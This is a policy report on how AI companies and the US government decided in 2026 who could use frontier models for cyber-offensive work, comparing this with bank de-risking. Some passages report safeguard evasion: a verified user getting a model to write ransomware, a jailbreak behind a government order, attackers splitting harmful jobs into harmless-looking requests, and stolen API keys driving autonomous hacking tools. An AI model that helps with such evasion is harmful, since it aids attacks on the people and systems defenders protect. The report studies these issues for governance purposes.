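This was one order, whereas banks had years of fines to learn from. It is also unsettled whether a developer must pay damages for a customer's attack. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) wonders whether Anthropic built its verification programme for safety or for legal protection, and expects the first lawsuit to show whether the programme was worthwhile.

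Lawmakers could increase L. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable for certain critical harms, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes shielding companies that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over users' misuse. That would reduce L but could make companies less careful. US agencies rejected a similar shield for banks because of this concern.

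The costs of checking customers are only partly similar for banks and AI companies. Both have to verify an applicant's identity and assess the application whether the applicant brings in $400 or $200,000, so this cost is highest relative to revenue for small customers. Monitoring is cheaper for an AI company than it was for banks. Bank staff had to investigate alerts, whereas a classifier scores each request to an AI model automatically, so monitoring a light user costs little.

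Refusal may cost an AI company even less than it cost a bank. A bank loses all the fees from an account it closes, but a researcher refused a higher tier may keep paying the AI company for the ordinary model, in which case m is close to zero.

The evidence that AI companies copy one another's exclusions is weak. Axios described the leading labs as converging on selective access, but companies with similar programmes can still make different decisions about the same applicant. Banks had a stronger reason to copy one another, because correspondent banks could cut off a bank that kept customers they considered too risky.

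Banks' withdrawal from whole regions may also have a parallel among AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) found no African organisation in the Mythos programme and attributed this to Anthropic's strategic choices, not to African organisations failing to apply. But the programme began with about 50 partners and left out most organisations everywhere, so this alone does not show that Anthropic avoids Africa.

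### Where they differ

No general law requires AI companies to verify security customers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's review of state laws, describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI set up a voluntary scheme and did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the National Law Review.

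AI companies can accept an unusual applicant more easily than banks can, because they don't risk failing an inspection. However, they also have no official standard for how much checking is enough. *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024) lists legal uncertainty among the reasons banks do more than the law requires. AI companies also have no rule directing them to judge applicants case by case, as banks do under FATF's standards.

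*Debanked* (2024), from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, defends a bank's freedom to refuse customers but argues that this freedom becomes perverse once the government enlists banks to fight crime. That objection is weaker against a company that sets its own rules, though the June order brought Anthropic's situation closer to that of the banks.

The possible scale of harm supports stricter access. One laundered payment usually does limited damage, while one working exploit could disable a hospital network, so a risk that a bank could reasonably accept may be too high for an AI company. In the formal model of AI markets in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a company can profit from restricting access to its best model, but the restriction can still benefit society if the potential harm to outsiders is large and tighter access reduces it quickly. A company's commercial interest in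 tiered access therefore does not prove that its safety reason is false.

An AI company can also examine the work itself, including the code, the target and the instructions, whereas a remittance firm's bank saw a pooled sum but not who had sent it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing whole topics is too crude and proposes judging requests on several features that affect the balance between offence and defence. This should favour the researcher. If reviewing her early work costs $50 and lowers the estimate of her risk to 1 in 30,000, the checks and the expected loss total about $367, and the company can serve her.

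The content of requests is limited evidence, because an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares this to how bank customers broke up transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Seeing the content may also increase an AI company's exposure, because the company would find it harder to plead ignorance after an attack.

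Losing access to a model usually does less damage than losing a bank account. Some remittance firms could not operate regularly without an account. A researcher without the model can still work by hand or use an open-weight model, which she can download and run without the developer's permission. These alternatives weaken her claim to access, but attackers can use them too, so the case for refusing her is also weaker.

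AI companies want security customers, whereas many banks saw remittance firms as a nuisance. Axios pointed out that selective access lets the labs make money from their strongest models while keeping them restricted. Customers who find important flaws also bring good publicity. These incentives favour applicants, but they probably help well-known companies more than unknown volunteers.

An AI company may also be less welcoming to outsiders who test its claims. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that if only a few organisations can run a model, others cannot easily evaluate its false positives or the quality of its patches.

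### What other writers have taken from finance

Several proposals treat banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a success to copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls KYC for computing power "a natural extension of its success in finance". This overstates the success, because the same checks led banks to close the accounts of some remittance firms and charities.

Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. They also put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $274.1 billion in 2022.

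Egan and Heim expect the burden on cloud providers to be low, because their scheme would cover only the handful of customers who train the largest models. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and an identity check costs very little by comparison. The same reasoning does not apply to access programmes, which have to check thousands of people who may each bring in a few hundred dollars. Egan and Heim also suggest that providers share information about customers to catch evasion. If access programmes did this, an honest researcher wrongly rejected by one company could be rejected by others as well.

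The best argument against the comparison with de-risking is that verification can widen access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that verifying users' identities can help a system refuse fewer legitimate requests and catch more harmful ones. Heavier checks gave banks a reason to stop serving remittance firms, whereas an AI company that blocks exploit work for everyone by default can use identity checks to start allowing it. The paper warns that relying on certificates that are unavailable in some countries could exclude legitimate researchers, and it recommends manual approval for them in the meantime. BlueDot, which explains AI safety proposals, also cautions that bank-style checks on AI users would take time and money and could keep some people and businesses out.

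Others doubt that the checks identify attackers. Wright (2026), in *The Gatekeeper is in Washington; the Gates are in the City*, argues that a criminal group could pass by setting up a respectable-looking consultancy with certified staff. He gives no example, but the trouble financial regulators have with shell companies makes it plausible. Helton passed Anthropic's check within a few days in April 2026 and then got Claude to write ransomware, which his approval did not cover. His test shows that the approved tier had weak limits at the time, though a single trial cannot show how often they failed. If honest small applicants struggle to pass a check that determined attackers can fake, the check adds to c without lowering p much.

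### Which lessons carry over

AI companies have the same incentive as banks to refuse small customers, because it arises wherever a firm bears the consequences of misuse and other people receive most of the benefit of honest use. Guidance telling banks to judge each customer individually changed little while the fines stayed large. Similarly, a promise of fairness from an AI company will probably achieve little unless checks get cheaper or wrongful refusals begin to have consequences for the company.

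AI companies already exclude individuals from Daybreak Red and Red Team Access, however good the applicant's record. Refusing a whole class of applicant fits the definition of de-risking, at least for the work those tiers cover. The companies may exclude individuals because they bring in little revenue, or because they believe an organisation can better prove it has permission to attack a system.

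The claim that small defenders are refused more often than large ones of equal risk is also unproven, since nobody outside the companies knows the real values of p and L. Another conjecture is that exclusion makes misuse harder to detect. McGough describes an international bank that cut off a correspondent over suspicious payments and then could not trace those payments during its own investigation. An AI company that turns a researcher away also stops seeing her work, but whether it loses useful warning signs depends on where she and the attackers go next.

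## Deciding what to restrict, for whom, and who decides

A company must decide which abilities are dangerous enough to restrict before it can weigh the risk of serving a particular researcher. In 2026, AI companies made these decisions, many security experts disputed them, and the US government took over some of them.

### The case for restriction

People who favour restriction point to what the newest models can do. Anthropic has said it limits some of its technology to selected customers because the models can surpass human experts at finding and exploiting flaws (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, 2026). OpenAI made a milder claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in June. It said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, but that combining it with other tools could create unforeseen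 risks. It therefore added stronger safeguards and released the model in stages (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

A recent British test supports the claim about ability. Two models have now solved the hardest of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute had not planted a flaw in this range, so the models had to find their own way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", and its post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that such progress changes the risk for every organisation.

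Attackers can also pass for defenders in the tools they use, as well as in how they word their requests. Some of the software used in recent attacks began as a tool for red teaming, in which testers attack an organisation with its permission.

Defenders also need time after a flaw is found, because the software's maker has to write a fix and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one server without the fix. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that the NCSC's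 technology chief had already told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

Suppose a software maker needs 30 days to fix a flaw and hospitals need another 30 to install the fix. If attackers get a new model on the same day as the software maker and immediately find the same flaw, they have 60 days to exploit it. Giving the software maker the model 60 days earlier would leave attackers no time to do so. But this head start ends as soon as attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, so its value depends on how far unrestricted models lag behind the restricted one.

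When Horne spoke, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws found. This could mean that the danger was overstated, or that giving defenders the strongest models first was working.

### What resold access does to identity checks

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model run hacking tools and choose its next step. Artex, the framework then getting the most attention, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because people could combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

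It also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So the autumn attacks are good evidence that AI helps attackers, but weaker evidence for restricting the strongest models, which these attackers apparently did not need. Supporters of restriction can answer that the attackers settled for weaker models because they could not get the strongest. Deciding between these readings would require data on which models the attackers used and how many had tried to get better ones.

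An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't have to pass an identity check. When an account is resold, the AI company may have checked someone, but not the person now using it. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and a secret key identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can send requests as that customer.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports the security firm Bitsight's finding that stolen keys were being used to pay for an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums. Amazon's threat researchers saw attackers use Artex to search for more keys in LiteLLM and Dify, two applications that connect to AI companies' models. Amazon observed this on decoy servers, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Its evidence therefore shows what the attackers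 wanted but not how many keys they got. Both findings concern API keys in general, not accounts that had passed an access programme's checks.

When a customer resells access to a model, the AI company knows the customer but not who is using the model, just as a remittance firm's bank knew the firm but not who had sent the money. Stricter checks on who gets access don't solve this, and they make approved accounts more valuable to thieves.

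The risk of theft also affects the independent researcher in the earlier example, whom the company could afford to serve only if her annual risk of an incident was below 1 in 20,000. Suppose the risk that she misuses the model herself is 1 in 30,000, and the risk that someone steals her key and misuses it is 1 in 15,000. The total is 1 in 10,000, so the company refuses her, mostly because of the risk of theft. If she had to confirm her identity with a physical security key whenever she asked for exploit work, and this cut the risk of theft by 90%, the total would fall to 1 in 25,000. The company could then accept her, provided the extra login step cost less than $50 a year. For an honest applicant, protecting the account may therefore reduce risk more than a longer application form would.

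A company that sees an attack coming from a customer's account has to stop it at once. But if the account was stolen, banning the customer for good wrongly excludes the victim.

### A framework for matching users to abilities

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a framework for deciding who should get which hacking-related abilities, an approach it calls differential access. The institute argues that developers tend to ask only how someone could misuse an ability, and that they should also ask which defenders could use it safely.

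The framework offers developers three approaches. Under Promote Access, a developer releases low-risk abilities widely and encourages defenders to adopt them. Under Manage Access, it verifies users and gives some of them more access than others. Under Deny by Default, it gives access to only a select few. The institute reserves this last approach for extreme cases, such as a model that would give poorly funded hackers the abilities of a state. Even then, it wants defenders to benefit; for example, the model's owner could run test attacks for organisations that are not allowed to use the model themselves.

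To choose between these options, a developer first scores the model's skill in each area. The institute suggests a scale based on the AI Security Institute's, from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-funded state. The model's overall score is its highest in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5. The developer then sets a goal, which largely determines who gets access before anyone reads an application. A developer that wants to reduce flaws in open-source software would favour researchers and maintainers, while one that wants to protect power grids would favour companies that sell security products to energy firms.

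Next, the developer assesses each defender's maturity and criticality. Maturity is how secure and well run an organisation is, and how ready it is to use AI tools. Criticality is how much the digital world or essential services depend on it. Makers of major operating systems score high on both, and the institute calls them "Keystone Defenders". Many energy companies are critical but not mature. The institute calls independent researchers "Force Multipliers", which are mature enough to use the tools well but less critical.

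The institute illustrates Manage Access with three sample tiers.

| Sample tier | Example users | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of operating systems, large security vendors, software suppliers | Full model with minimal safeguards |
| 2 | Smaller security vendors, start-ups, security researchers | Can write exploits that prove a flaw is real, but not detailed plans to attack a named target |
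| 3 | Everyone else | Ordinary model with safeguards against dual-use work |

The institute also describes four example schemes, of which Scheme B is the most relevant to this report. A classifier would block dual-use requests from most users, but a large number of vetted researchers, including bug bounty hunters and academics, could use the model to develop exploits. They would pass a know-your-customer check, confirm their identity again when they used the advanced features, and accept closer logging. The institute thinks tens of thousands of skilled people might qualify. Developers may hesitate to run such a scheme for fear of liability, so the institute suggests that governments give legal protection to those that run one with proper safeguards.

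The companies' programmes in autumn 2026 were stricter than this, since Daybreak Red and Red Team Access did not admit individuals. The companies could fairly reply that the institute was writing before Mythos, and that under the institute's own framework, access should tighten as models improve. The institute also predicts that independent researchers would be among the first to lose dual-use access after a sharp rise in model capability, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

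Many of the framework's measures also favour large organisations. The measures of criticality include revenue, market share and number of users. Evidence of maturity includes security certificates, outside audits, AI staff, patents and membership of industry groups that share threat information. Even the minimum standard includes a record of resolving security incidents and a process for overseeing how staff use the model, though a lone researcher may never have had an incident to resolve and has no staff.

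It makes sense to put large organisations first, because their fixes can reach many people. Windows runs on more than 1.4 billion active devices, so an early fix from Microsoft may protect more people than a small firm could reach in years. But criticality is a poor measure for researchers, because it describes the applicant rather than the software she studies. A lone researcher scores low even if she examines a free software library that thousands of companies depend on. A programme could correct this by asking applicants which software they work on and scoring that instead. The institute itself warns that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between defenders with plenty of resources and those with few.

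### The case against narrow gates

The best-known objection was an open letter responding to the government order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Security experts sent it to the US Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director on 14 June, two days after the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the security company Corridor, organised the letter. It had 54 signatories at first and more than 100 by the next day, according to Poireault (2026) in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*.

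The signatories accepted that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said they were "not uniquely good". Many signatories already used other models, including open ones, for the same work. They said Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, and China's government probably had better unreleased models. An order that blocked Fable and Mythos would therefore take good tools from defenders without taking much from their opponents. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

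They also disputed the evidence about the jailbreak behind the order. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Stamos read an analysis of the research and told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the order had a factual basis.

Some of the signatories had a commercial interest, since they worked for companies that use these models or build products on them. Their letter also called it dangerous to take away "the best capabilities", but defenders lose little when one model disappears if others are nearly as good. Losing it could still be dangerous if a small advantage matters more to defenders, who have to find every serious flaw in a system, than to attackers, who need only one, but the letter does not show that it does.

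The claim that Mythos was nothing special also dates from June. The December test suggests that the strongest models have since moved ahead, though open models may catch up again within months. If they do, restricting access gives defenders a head start of months, which they can use only if the right people get access at the beginning. A long application queue could use up much of that time.

The letter is a weaker argument against tiers in general. The signatories praised the steps Anthropic had taken to stop people using Fable for attacks, and asked the government to assess risk through an open, scientific process. They objected to an abrupt order with little public evidence behind it, not to the idea that some uses need a check.

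### How the US government became a gatekeeper

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI under which companies could voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government would see a model before any "trusted partner" did, and a classified threshold would determine which models the order covered, as RUSI pointed out.

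Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further with its directive against foreign nationals. It applied to those inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, told Poireault that cutting off access so suddenly would create "chaos", including for any critical industries that had been given the models.

On 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. It returned later, and by the autumn Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable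 5.2, to the public. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with no law, process or oversight.

The companies' own warnings helped bring this about. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought the warning had some truth to it but had alarmed everyone. When a company justifies its access tiers by describing its model's dangers, it gives the government a reason to take over the list of who gets access.

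By July this seemed to have happened. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to CNBC's sources, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The report relies on two anonymous sources. The approval requirement cannot have closed every route to access, since individuals could still apply to both companies' lower tiers in the autumn.

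The administration finished its framework for reviewing models on 1 August but did not publish it. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were confidential. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. The exemption spares small developers a burden, but it also leaves out one of the two sources of access that the NCSC later linked to the autumn attacks.

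In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed the text to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The groups argued that this secrecy protected the biggest companies. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

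Outsiders did not understand how the list of trusted partners worked either. Its members get the most advanced models before the public does, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A small security firm that wanted to join could not tell whether it had failed a requirement, applied incorrectly or never had a chance.

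Secrecy about the threshold has some justification, because a published list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Secrecy about the eligibility rules is harder to justify, because telling a company that it needs a certain certificate or a clean legal record reveals nothing about hacking. RUSI contrasts the American approach with that of the European Union, where published law sets out the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models. The EU's rules cover access for regulators, not researchers, but they show that a government can examine powerful models under public rules.

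### What a nationality rule does to an international field

The June directive sorted users by nationality, but a company that sells to the general public usually doesn't know its customers' citizenship, so it can't cut off only the foreign ones. The safest way for Anthropic to comply was to cut off Americans too.

Even a company that knew everyone's citizenship would exclude more people than the rule covers, because security researchers work in teams. If a fifth of a firm's researchers are foreign nationals and the firm assigns researchers at random to teams of five, about two thirds of the teams will include at least one foreign national. Each of those teams has to give up the model, keep a colleague away from its results or drop the colleague from the project. Anthropic would have faced the same problem with its own staff, and the employees it had to exclude might have included those best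 placed to fix the jailbreak.

Restricting model access by nationality can also make software less secure for users in the country that imposes the rule. A researcher in Warsaw who finds a flaw in an American company's product normally reports it to that company, and its American customers get the fix. If a rule denies her the AI models she uses, those customers lose some of that protection. Open-source projects such as the Linux kernel depend on contributors in many countries, so a nationality rule would give access to some of the people repairing the same code and deny it to others.

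The government had reasons to focus on foreign users. RUSI cites Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. American police can also reach a suspect in the United States more easily than one abroad. But citizenship is weak evidence about a particular researcher, and a foreign agent with a stolen American key would pass a citizenship check. Barring all foreign nationals closely resembles de-risking and is much broader than the companies' own country rules.

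Fortune (2026) recalled the US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, labelled it a munition that could not leave the country, and encouraged people to wear it across the border. His protest worked because the code was short enough to fit on a shirt. Fable and Mythos run on servers their maker controls, so the government can cut off access to them, which it could never do with a published formula. The comparison fits open-weight models much better, since nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

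RUSI argues that allied countries learned from the episode that they could lose access to a leading model overnight, and that this will push them towards building their own or relying on open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model. A European hospital that uses an American model to find and patch flaws now has good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, even a less capable one.

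## What applicants must prove, and who cannot

Even when no government order excludes a defender, they still have to satisfy the company that runs the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish entry rules and revise them often, so the table uses the versions in force in early December 2026. Anthropic dates its rules 6 October, but they cover Mythos 5.2, which was released in November, so the company must have edited them since. OpenAI gives no fixed date for its rules, which cover GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November.

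| | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | Anthropic: Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults, organisations | Organisations | Individuals, organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Documents | Individuals: government ID. Organisations: form and business check | As for organisations in Blue, with stronger verification | Government ID, description of the work; organisations add registration details | Also proof of a security programme or of testing credentials | Also proof of authority to test critical systems |
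| Security controls | Individuals: Advanced Account Security and a hardware key | Single sign-on; for GPT-6 Cyber, a list of approved network addresses | MFA, API keys replaced weekly; from 15 December, phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant MFA, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | As Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
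| Paid plan | Required for individuals | Business or enterprise customers | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise plan or API | Enterprise plan or API |
| Data retention | Customer's existing settings | Customer's existing settings | Required unless exempt | Required unless exempt | Required unless exempt |
| Seats | No published limit | No published limit | No default limit; one for an individual | 75 | 25 |
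| Target review time | None published | None published | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Work for clients | Through a separate partner programme | Through a separate partner programme | Separate approval | Separate approval | Separate approval |

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) means proving who you are with something besides a password. The phishing-resistant kind, such as a physical key, also protects against fake login pages. Single sign-on lets an employer control all its staff's logins from one place.

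Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access are inconsistent about API keys. The application checklist requires customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, but the setup instructions require them to turn keys off altogether. A small firm that builds its tools around weekly key replacement may have to rebuild those tools after approval.

### What an individual can get

Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development. That tier includes the Mythos models, but Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to use them.

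When OpenAI announced Daybreak Red in August, it described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. It now accepts only organisations for Red, and individuals can apply only for Blue. Some individuals have access to Red as an exception, but there is no way to apply for an exception.

How much an independent researcher loses depends on her work. In August, OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced exploit tasks, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, so Blue added almost nothing for this work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The test covered only this kind of request, and Blue may still help a great deal with sorting bug reports or analysing malware.

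A Blue user can also get better access through her employer. On GPT-6 Astra, she gets fewer refusals if her organisation is approved for Red, but the standard safeguards apply if she works alone.

An individual applying for Blue must meet the plan and account-security requirements before starting the identity check. Advanced Account Security turns off passwords, texted login codes and ordinary email recovery. The applicant needs two secure ways to sign in, and at least one must be a physical key certified to the FIDO2 industry standard. OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored on a phone as the physical key, and it currently rejects two TrustKey models. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

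The identity check includes a government ID and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI refuses applicants the check shows to be under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* also excludes accounts that an employer manages. A hospital technician therefore can't use her managed work account to apply as an individual while her employer hesitates.

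### Grounds for refusing an organisation

An earlier October version of Anthropic's rules listed five considerations that could count against an organisation. Its main business might fall outside defence, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it was and what it did. Anthropic also considered the laws where the organisation operated and the risk that someone would divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to give them access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, who might repurpose the work. The last consideration was the tier, since the requirements rise with each one and the US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access.

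The current rules omit this list. Anthropic may have dropped the considerations or just stopped publishing them, and an applicant can't tell which. The difference matters most for the two that an honest firm can't easily change, its country and its type of customer. A firm that protects a police force's data does defensive work, but it serves the type of customer that made Anthropic more cautious. Refusing all such firms, regardless of their individual track records, would be de-risking.

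### Four invented applicants

Suppose four people apply to both companies. All have a suitable paid plan and an accepted ID, live where both programmes operate, and own a hardware key if they need one.

The self-employed bug hunter has sent companies several valid reports, but the companies kept the details confidential, so she has no published flaw to her name. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires one at the lower tier, and Anthropic names bug bounty hunters among the people Defense Access is for. Anthropic also treats her independent bounty work as internal use, so she does not need its separate approval for client work. She can therefore apply to both companies, but approval is discretionary. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen security more widely, and Anthropic reviews her description of her work. She has little public evidence to offer either company.

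Under the rules, she can't apply for Red or Red Team Access as an individual. If she registered a one-person company, she could apply to OpenAI for Red, and OpenAI would decide at its discretion. Anthropic would require the company to have a credential in its own name, because small firms without one need two certified testers.

The two-person testing firm has a different problem. It registered eight months ago and earns all its income by testing other companies' systems. Anthropic considers a testing firm for Red Team Access if it has one of four proofs in its own name:

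- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw
- an accreditation, such as one from the testing body CREST.

A smaller firm without any of these must have registered at least a year ago and must describe its testing services publicly. It also needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. The eight-month-old firm is four months too young to qualify this way under the published criteria. One recent CVE credit in the firm's name would remove the age requirement, though Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

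Anthropic grants a lower tier, if the applicant qualifies, while it reviews an application for a higher one. The firm might therefore get Defense Access, but that tier does not cover penetration tests. Anthropic also requires a further application for each service the firm offers to clients.

OpenAI has no published minimum age for a company, so it could approve the firm for Red at its discretion. Approval would not help much, because OpenAI forbids customers from using Daybreak to provide security services to others. To serve clients, the firm would have to join OpenAI's partner programme, where admission is also discretionary. Partners can get Blue or Red and use them for work such as penetration testing, according to Cyber Daily. OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* invites firms to register for "a future phase" of the programme but does not promise them access.

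A 17-year-old who maintains a small open-source library that many companies use cannot get individual access from OpenAI, which refuses individuals under 18. Anthropic's programme rules list open-source maintainers as suitable applicants and give no minimum age, but its general consumer terms have required users to be at least 18, which would exclude him before anyone reviewed his work. An adult who helps run the project could apply, but individual access covers only the person approved. If a nonprofit foundation runs the project, it could apply as an organisation. OpenAI states its age limit only for individual applicants, so whether the foundation could then add him would be a matter of discretion.

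The regional hospital has two security staff and hires an outside firm to test its systems once a year. It can apply for Blue or for Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. Approval is discretionary in both cases but seems likely, since the hospital can easily prove what it is. It can't meet Anthropic's requirements for an in-house red team because it doesn't have one. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

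The hospital's access to exploit testing then depends on another organisation's application. Its tester needs Red Team Access and approval to run a managed service, in which the tester's staff use the model and the hospital receives only the results. At OpenAI, the tester must be a partner, because the hospital may not share its Daybreak access with outsiders. If the hospital has hired the eight-month-old firm, which failed to qualify at Anthropic, the hospital also cannot get tests that use Claude with Red Team Access.

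### When the identity check fails

Honest applicants can fail even the simplest requirement, proving their identity online. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, physical, government-issued photo ID. The company does not accept mobile driving licences, temporary paper IDs, student cards or scans. Someone waiting for a replacement licence may therefore fail despite having valid proof of identity.

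Errors in identity-verification software matter more to access programmes than a lack of documents does, because they affect people who have documents. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, but many of them are children in poor countries, and few are likely to apply for exploit tools.

The US General Services Administration tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an ID photo. *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (2024) reports the results for 3,991 people. One product wrongly rejected about 10% of them, at similar rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. These results show that the choice of product can determine who gets access, but they do not show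 how accurate Persona's checks for OpenAI and Anthropic are.

Letting people try again fixes many, but not all, of these errors. If a check wrongly rejected 10% of honest people at random, only one in a thousand would fail three times in a row. But if the software cannot match a particular person's face to an old photograph, she will probably fail every time. Anthropic reports that a better photograph or another ID resolves most failures, and it lets people who run out of attempts contact its staff. OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff can't override the result. Neither company's guidance includes failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how many honest applicants drop out at this point.

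Anthropic wants the name on an applicant's evidence to match the person it has verified. To pass the check, a bug hunter whose whole record is under a pseudonym has to link it to her legal name, which she may have good reason to keep private if she investigates criminals.

### The companies' reply

The companies can fairly answer that most security work needs no approval. Anthropic leaves plainly benign work open to everyone, and OpenAI lists secure code review, patching and threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) as work that users can do without approval. This probably covers most of what the 17-year-old needs to maintain his library. It does little for the two testers, whose clients pay them to show that an attack works.

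Small firms also have their own route into Red Team Access, which replaces expensive accreditation with evidence that many of them already have. A two-person firm can use it after a year if both people hold certificates, but it does not help one-person firms.

Defenders can also get help from Mythos through other companies' security products. Anthropic considers this safer than direct access because malicious users can't steer the model directly. The hospital could buy such a product without passing any check for Red Team Access. But a bug hunter needs to try her own ideas and follow unexpected results, and these products prevent that.

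Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, starting with a few large grants. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits, and TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* lists local governments, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and organisations with few security resources among the intended recipients. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Credits help maintainers who can't afford a subscription, but not anyone who fails the identity check.

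### What cheaper proof could replace

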